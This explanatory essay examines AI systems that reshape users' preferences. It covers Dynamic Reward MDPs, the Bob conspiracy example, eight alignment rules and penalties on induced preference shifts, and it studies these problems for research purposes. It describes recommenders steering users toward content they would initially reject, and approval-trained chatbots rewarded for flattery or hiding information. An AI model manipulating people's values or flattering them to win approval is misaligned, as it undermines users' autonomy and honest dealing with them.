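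Views on current issues differ from tastes in music, and a few weeks or months is short compared with the years people spend with a recommender. The bottled-water study is another reason not to assume that exposure creates liking, because shoppers who had to buy another brand before a hurricane went straight back to their old one. The halfway rule in Ruth's example is therefore an assumption used to show what could happen. Real shifts may be far smaller, though even a small shift could matter in a system with hundreds of millions of users.

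### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for deciding what a system should aim at when it can change the person it serves. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An ordinary MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is

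$$M = \langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

$S$ contains the states of the outside world and $A$ the system's actions. $\Theta$ contains the person's possible cognitive states, meaning anything that affects how they judge an event, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, and the transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ and $\theta$ to a new world state $s'$ and a new cognitive state $\theta'$.

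In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first finds them awful and gives seeing them a score of −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. From the third step on, showing him conspiracy theories scores better than leaving him alone. The original Bob would want the system never to show them, while the later Bob would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by the standards of every self.

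The choir example works the same way. Suppose Ruth values each of the first ten rehearsals at 2 and each later one at 18, while a jazz evening is always worth 6 to her. After ten weekly rehearsals, she is 40 points worse off than if she had gone to jazz. Each later rehearsal is worth 12 points more than jazz, so the choir's total is higher from the fourteenth week. A system that plans ten weeks ahead would leave her alone, and one that plans twenty weeks ahead would push her to join, whatever she said in August.

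Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the highest long-run average reward achievable after the change exceeds the highest achievable without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. Clickbait gets more clicks today but damages users' trust in the platform later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step is the most likely to recommend it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

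### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what the system should maximise. The rules differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced |
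| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, as long as their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
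| Myopic | The person's now, one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen set of preferences, such as idealised ones | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

A recommender that learns to collect as many clicks as possible over time is roughly maximising real-time reward. Maximising real-time reward is also close to a rule for personal decisions that Pettigrew rejects because it makes abandoning one's values too easy. Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people read answers and then compare them. This training rewards a model for flattering people or hiding information if doing so wins their approval. The comparisons with recommenders and chatbots rest on simplifying assumptions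 about how developers train them.

Rewarding a system according to a person's initial preferences seems safer, since the system gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by. But if the person is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system is rewarded for keeping them interested in conspiracy theories, and for reviving that interest if it fades.

The initial-reward rule can also change people by accident. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate the life. The rule still has the assistant encourage him for ever, even though he loses 10 points a step by his new standards.

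ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Ruth's present self values jazz above the choir, so ParetoUD would forbid the assistant from steering her into the choir, however much she would later love it. In Bob's case, it permits only leaving him alone.

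Each of the eight rules either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Carroll and colleagues established this with small invented examples, which show that a rule can fail but not how often it would in practice. They also assumed that the system knows exactly how people change. They argue that this strengthens the result, because the problem remains even with perfect forecasts.

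The formal model can't resolve the problem by itself, because the same numbers can represent very different situations. If Bob's −100 and +100 represented exercises that he dreads and later loves, the influence might seem kind.

### Measuring and limiting induced shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to make one of these ideas practical in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They use logs of past behaviour to train a model of how people's preferences respond to what they see. The model predicts how preferences would shift under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The researchers compare these predicted shifts with shifts they consider safe, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and train the recommender to keep the two close.

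In Ruth's example, the induced shift by September is 7.5 percentage points, the difference between 37.5% and 30%. A recommender with such a penalty would have to weigh any extra listening against that shift. In the researchers' simulations, penalised recommenders avoided manipulating people and still kept them engaged.

The simulated users had known preferences, so the researchers could check their estimates. A real service has no record of how Ruth behaves without recommendations, which makes the 30% very hard to estimate. The later DR-MDP paper adds that staying close to a person's natural development would also prevent a system from helping someone who is drifting into something bad.

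Qiu and colleagues study the same feedback over centuries in PG-Coevolve, the ProgressGym task in which the AI system both learns from people and influences them. At each step, they move the language model that stands in for people towards the next century's values and also train it on the AI system's outputs. The scoring follows PG-Predict, but uses the simulated people's values instead of the AI system's.

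The task can expose systems that freeze people's values, as it was designed to do. But it also gives credit for pushing people towards later values by any means, so a system that persuaded its simulated people with bad arguments could score as well as one that used good ones.

### What would make a change legitimate

One possible test is whether the person approves of the change afterwards. Pettigrew discusses this test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. He reports an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily pass this test. Pettigrew's alternative draws on his weighting of selves, so it also counts the person's values before the nudge.

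Prior approval avoids Bob's problem. If Ruth asks the assistant in August to help her learn to love choral music, the assistant has a good reason to play her more of it than she would pick for herself. But Alice also gave clear instructions in advance and later withdrew them, so prior approval can't settle every case. It also doesn't help with changes that nobody thought to ask for.

Callard's account suggests that it matters how the change comes about. She holds that teachers, parents and lovers do transform people, but typically only when the person takes part. By that standard, a course of listening that Ruth follows and can question is very different from gradual changes to her playlists that she never notices. The standard doesn't cover every case, since Callard also allows that people absorb many early values without taking part in this way. DR-MDPs can't represent the standard directly,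 because their reward functions score what happens to a person but not the change from one set of preferences to another.

Researchers disagree about how much a system should influence people's preferences. Some have proposed keeping preferences fixed, and several groups have tried to remove every incentive for a system to influence people. Others build tutors and therapy chatbots whose purpose is to change the people who use them. Carroll and colleagues think that designers can't avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Pettigrew writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

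The reason a system changes a person's tastes also matters, and a record of the person's choices doesn't contain it. If the music service plays Ruth more choral music because she asked for help, it should stop when she says she has had enough. If it plays her more because choral listeners cancel their subscriptions less often, her growing taste for the music isn't evidence that the service is serving her.
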